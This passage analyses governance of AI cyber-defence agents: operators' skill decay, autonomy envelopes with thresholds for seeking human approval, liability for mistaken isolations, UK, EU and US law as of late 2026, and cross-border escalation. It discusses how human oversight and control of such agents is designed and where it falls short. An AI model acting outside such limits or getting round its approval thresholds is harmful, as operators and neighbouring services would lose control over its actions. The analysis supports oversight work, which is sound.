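How often people need to rehearse depends on the skill. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 articles and found that speed and accuracy decline most when surgeons take time away. The loss depends on how complex the task is, how well they had mastered it and how long they were away. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average practical score fell from 16.3 to 14.8 within two months of a refresher course, although their knowledge scores rose. If security work is similar, an annual exercise is too infrequent to keep people quick, and a written test would not reveal the decline.

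A cheaper way to practise is to do some ordinary work without the AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of AI in radiotherapy planning, describes a cancer doctor who prepares at least one treatment plan a week without it to keep in practice. The six analysts could each work one shift a month without the agent. If they work at half speed on those shifts, the centre loses 288 hours a year, or about £11,500 at £40 an hour. If this practice cuts an outage handled without the agent from 20 hours to 12, and the centre loses its agent in one serious incident every two years, each hour of service saved costs about £2,900. That is cheap for a hospital but probably too much for a small office.

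Analysts may miss attacks while they practise working without the AI agent. The centre can reduce this risk by leaving the agent running but hiding its output until the end of the shift. Comparing the agent's decisions with the analysts' would also show which skills are fading.

Keeping old software as a backup is harder to justify than keeping a written procedure, because the software needs security updates and someone who understands it, and it gives intruders another way in. A bank that keeps its old payment rules but never updates them may find in a crisis that they block half its customers. For most services, a short written procedure and a few practised people will be enough. A complete second system makes sense for the few functions that a country cannot lose even for an hour, if it doesn't depend on the same logins, network or cloud company as the AI it would replace.

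## Settling who may authorise automated action

A hospital's managers can let an AI agent isolate office laptops because the laptops belong to the hospital. The decision is harder when the action could affect other companies or another country, or when the state wants to act on a private network. Those actions require legal authority and someone who is accountable for mistakes.

### The governance latency gap

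*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can judge or approve the action. Its example is a smart grid, an electricity network that computers monitor and adjust continuously. Defence software in a substation detects commands that seem designed to tamper with the protection relays, which disconnect overloaded lines. Within milliseconds, the software isolates part of the control network, reroutes the operators' traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It needs a person's approval to change the relays' settings or switch power lines, but the steps it takes without approval could still disrupt a neighbouring grid.

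The group argues that four assumptions behind existing rules fail in this case.

| Assumption | What happens in the smart grid |
|---|---|
| An identifiable person makes each decision | No operator chose to isolate the network, though designers, suppliers and managers all influenced the choice |
| People warn others before taking a serious step | The software blocks traffic before anyone can telephone the neighbouring operator |
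| People can follow the reasoning at the time | Investigators have to reconstruct it from logs |
| The effects stay within one jurisdiction | Rerouted or blocked traffic may disrupt a grid abroad |

The case is invented. Yazdinejad and colleagues call fully autonomous defence "largely conceptual or early stage", and most systems in critical infrastructure still follow fixed rules under human supervision.

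The gap is also narrower than the example suggests. For decades, protection relays have disconnected power lines in a fraction of a second without anyone approving each disconnection, because engineers choose the settings beforehand and answer for them. Many attacks also leave time for approval, since even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed hours to get through AISI's hardest test. The new difficulty is that software may choose among several permitted responses, so an engineer who knows when a relay will trip may not know which of four measures an agent will take.

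### Fixing the limits beforehand

Yazdinejad and colleagues want people to exercise their authority when they design the system, since they cannot approve every action later. The operator would set bounds on the software's autonomy in a written "autonomy envelope". It lists what the software may do alone, what equipment it must never alter, how long each action may last unless a person renews it, and what the system does if its sensors fail.

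A set of thresholds would determine when the software has to involve a person:

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is the time elapsed, confidence is the certainty the software assigns to its assessment, risk is the harm its response might do, and externality is the effect on other organisations. T and the three τs are the limits. If the software crosses any of them, it must request approval or continue with reduced powers.

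Suppose a grid company lets its software isolate part of the network for up to 15 minutes without approval if confidence that there is an attack is at least 90%, the chance of causing a power cut is at most 1%, and no other operator is affected. With 96% confidence and an estimated 0.2% chance of a power cut, the software may isolate that part unless doing so would affect another operator. If the part carries readings to a neighbouring grid, for example, a person must approve the isolation, however high the confidence. An attacker who learns this rule may choose to enter through shared connections, where the defence is slowest.

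The group proposes no values for these limits. It suggests checking them by counting how often the software requests help unnecessarily and how often it fails to request help when it should.

For audit, the software would record what it detected, how it assessed the threat, what it did, and which versions of the model and rules it used. Outsiders would need to be able to reconstruct events from protected logs without relying on the operator's account. Finally, operators in neighbouring countries would agree on acceptable automatic actions, warn each other of likely effects and use the same terms.

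### Authority granted in advance

A government needs a special legal power to disconnect a private company's servers, whereas a grid company can usually isolate its own equipment without one. Raieste and colleagues want parliament to grant this power in advance, for specific conditions, and courts to review its use afterwards. It would apply only to systems inside the country, and any action abroad would go through coalitions of allies. Data-protection law would still apply, and the authorities would practise using the power in joint exercises. The group favours using a contract instead wherever one could permit the same action.

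Suppose the national cyber security centre finds at two in the morning that an intruder is using a hosting company's servers to reach three hospitals. If the centre needs a court order to have the servers disconnected and no judge is available until ten, the intruder has eight more hours. If the centre was given the authority in advance, it can order the disconnection at once and justify it to a judge later.

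After a mistake, a court's review might lead to compensation for the hosting company, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient who lost hours while a hospital was offline. Courts also tend to review only the cases that somebody brings to them, so the law should require the centre to report every use of the power, including those nobody complains about.

Emergency powers can also spread to ordinary policing or surveillance. To guard against this, Raieste and colleagues want independent overseers who can inspect defensive tools and recommend suspending them. A stronger safeguard would be to have each order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renews it.

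A country that lets AI carry out official orders needs to settle who may act, as the Estonian proposal would, and what software may do on that person's behalf, as the autonomy envelope would.

### Who pays for a mistaken isolation

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a grid company's control server, and the resulting power cut costs £2 million. The operator, the supplier and the state could each be responsible, depending on what went wrong.

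| Cause | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The operator gave the agent wider permissions than the supplier advised | The operator |
| A faulty update made a healthy server look infected | The supplier, up to any limit in the contract |
| The government ordered the isolation on bad intelligence | The state if the law provides compensation, otherwise the operator |

The operator will usually be held responsible first, because it chose to use the agent and owes customers the service. Similarly, under the Five Eyes guidance on agents, as reported in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a human remains accountable for an agent's actions, but guidance does not determine who pays.

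An operator who responds to a real attack may still face consequences. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a bank may have to cancel login credentials or take systems offline to contain an intruder, and that doing so could push an important service beyond its impact tolerance. British financial regulators began consulting in November 2026 on guidance that would create no new rules but would influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps.

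How responsibility is divided between operator and supplier depends largely on their contract. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's unexpected action could be a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limitation of the technology. The contract should define these terms, because the supplier would prefer to call the action a limitation that the customer accepted, while the customer would prefer to call it a defect. The contract should also set a realistic limit on damages. If the supplier's liability stops at a year's fees of £150,000, the grid company bears £1.85 million of the loss even when the supplier's update caused the whole loss.

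Members of the public may have a separate claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. They can claim for injury or damage to private property without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, but a company cannot use the directive to claim for lost revenue.

No court appears to have decided who pays when a cyber-defence agent isolates the wrong system. Good records will matter in the first such case. A&O Shearman warns that early accounts of an incident tend to become the accepted version, so an error in an AI's investigation could end up in a report to the regulator.

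### What the law requires in December 2026

No binding rule in Britain, the EU or the United States appears to list which actions a cyber-defence agent may take without approval. Most of the relevant laws impose general duties that apply whether or not the operator uses AI.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | In force | Operators of essential services must manage security risks |
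| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Would cover more companies and add powers over AI incidents |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force, but some countries were late in adopting it | Covered organisations must manage risks and report serious incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting |
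| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Regulates some civilian AI, but excludes purely military and national-security uses |
| US grid security standards | In force | Large grid operators must protect their control systems |
| UK code on AI security, CISA's principles and Five Eyes guidance | Voluntary | Recommend safeguards for AI |

The British government's *Summary of the Bill* says the existing regulations cover disruption caused by equipment failure and human error as well as by hackers. An operator whose own AI agent cuts off a service could therefore have to answer to one of the twelve regulators. POST confirms that the 13-principle code on AI security is voluntary.

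The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go further. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give more detail within 72, even if the incident has not yet disrupted a service. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself.

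As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would also let a minister direct operators to take specific measures in response to a national-security threat, such as isolating a high-risk network (Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025)). This resembles the Estonian proposal, but a minister's power to instruct an operator does not authorise software to act by itself.

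According to Miller, of the security company HelmGuard, in *Cyber security*, a clause added in the House of Lords would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that many companies have no such oversight in the first place, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the clause that the government proposed in October as too broad, saying it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Both criticisms could be right, since a power can cover many companies but apply only after certain incidents.

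The government rejected another amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones that would have let the state shut down a malfunctioning or weaponised AI. It replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by a software company executive, argues that using one switch to shut down thousands of connected models would do more damage than the incident. It recommends revoking individual agents' access instead. That is better for most failures, but it requires operators to know what access each agent has.

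The EU's NIS2 directive makes an organisation's management responsible for approving and overseeing its security measures, whatever tools it uses. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law. In July 2026, Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported that the European Commission had taken Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for missing the deadline. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August and covers about 8,100 organisations as well as government bodies.

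An interruption of 20 or 30 minutes can count as a significant incident for some digital services, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). A cloud company might therefore have to report an outage that its own defensive agent caused, even if there was no attacker.

The supplier may have separate duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours, even if based outside the EU. The Act would normally cover an agent sold as software to install, but generally not a standalone cloud service.

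The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running electricity, water, gas or critical digital infrastructure. High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight. However, the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cyber security from the definition of safety components. An AI that monitors water pressure for danger could therefore be high-risk while the agent defending the same plant's network is not. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them, so operators need to check the current date.

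Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to manage serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, such as a targeting system used only by an army, although the laws of war still apply to that system. A product sold to both an army and a power company falls within the Act.

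The Commission's 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI is a programme of work, not a law. According to Osborne Clarke, it has three aims:

- Safe use of frontier AI, through a plan for giving defenders controlled access to advanced models and a secure platform where critical sectors can test them.
- Stronger cyber security, by enforcing existing laws and sharing more information about threats with AI companies.
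- More European capability, through a competition to develop AI for cyber security.

The testing platform could be especially useful to a small water company that cannot afford its own. But the plan does not settle who may authorise an agent to act.

The United States has no general federal law on when AI may act without approval in critical infrastructure. Large grid operators must follow mandatory security standards, whatever software they use. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and keep it under human oversight, but it does not cover national-security systems or private operators. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

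American law limits what a private defender can do. Accessing somebody else's computer without authorisation is generally a crime, as it is in Britain, and a company has no general right to do so in self-defence. If an agent follows an intruder into another company's server, the agent's owner could therefore be prosecuted.

### When a defensive action crosses a border

Suppose two countries share a power line. An agent in one of them blocks foreign internet addresses that it associates with an attack. The same addresses carry readings that the other country's operators use to keep the line stable. When those operators lose the readings during a political crisis, their government suspects sabotage. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that automatic actions like this could change the situation before diplomats have time to talk.

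A brief loss of readings would be very unlikely to justify military retaliation. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an "armed attack", which is a high threshold. But Raieste and colleagues point out that NATO has said several malicious cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack. A government that had already suffered several real attacks might interpret the mistake as part of the same campaign.

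If the two countries were already at war, the relevant definition would instead come from the law of armed conflict, which defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Calling a measure defensive therefore does not exempt it. States disagree about which cyber operations meet this definition. The *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026) from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, sets out four positions, each with some support.

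| A cyber operation is an attack if it | Would blocking the readings count? |
|---|---|
| Can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects | Only if the loss of readings was likely to do so |
| Makes a system fail so badly that it needs new parts | No, if the readings return when the block ends |
| Disables a system without physical damage | Possibly |
| Corrupts or destroys data | No, if the block only delays the data |

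The classification matters because attacks must meet stricter rules on protecting civilians. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) gives the example of two allies that use the same autonomous malware against a common enemy. One considers this an attack and applies the stricter rules, while the other does not. The example concerns offensive operations, but allies could disagree in the same way about a defensive action that disabled systems abroad. A new treaty to settle the question is unlikely for now.

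In peacetime, governments also have the UN's voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. Under these norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. Both norms depend on what a government intended or knew, so they are hard to apply when a private company's software causes the damage by mistake. Yazdinejad and colleagues identify this gap.

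The group proposes confidence-building measures, steps that help governments avoid misunderstanding each other. Neighbouring countries could agree on thresholds for automatic action, warn each other through a fixed channel, and exchange records soon after an incident. Friendly countries that share a grid could do this fairly easily. Rivals would be reluctant to reveal their thresholds, because an attacker could use them to avoid setting off the defences. Rivals could still exchange telephone numbers and agree to report mistakes quickly.

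Software could also check whether a system has special protection before acting against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem" to mark the computers of medical units that the law of war protects. NATO's cyber defence centre tested it in an exercise in 2025, and the project began moving towards practical use in July 2026. The emblem would not cover every hospital or all medical data, and countries still have to decide how to give it legal force.

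Britain plans to seek wider agreement on human control of AI when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one principle to be that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This would not require a person to approve each action beforehand, so an agent could still act alone within limits.

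### Whether approval rules make defenders too slow

The main objection to strict approval rules is that attackers will not wait for approval, so a country could follow a lawful process and always respond after the damage is done. According to ITPro, Britain's NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

Suppose malware spreads to one more of a grid company's substations every 2 minutes. An analyst takes 5 minutes to confirm the attack, a manager then takes 10 to approve a response, and a lawyer takes another 15 to check it. By then the malware has reached 15 more substations. If the analyst is authorised to act alone, it reaches only two or three. Much of the delay comes from the number of people who must agree, so removing unnecessary approvals may help almost as much as fully automating the response.

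While it waits, the agent could also take a temporary step, such as blocking all changes to the relays' settings for five minutes without disconnecting the substation. Engineers would have to test this step beforehand, because even a short block could interfere with an urgent repair.

Different actions need different people to authorise them.

| Action | Who should authorise it |
|---|---|
| Isolate a small part of the company's own network for 15 minutes | The company's managers, in advance |
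| Isolate a control server | The engineer on duty, at the time |
| Order another company to disconnect | A national authority, under a law that provides for court review |
| Block traffic that a neighbouring grid needs | Both operators, in an agreement made beforehand or by telephone at the time |
| Enter or disable a computer abroad | A government, after legal advice, and never the software alone |

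These rules will sometimes delay the response, especially when an attack moves through a connection that two countries share. The neighbouring operators should therefore agree what the agent may do if nobody answers the telephone. They might let it block the traffic for two minutes while the readings continue over a separate link, which they would have to build and test before a crisis.
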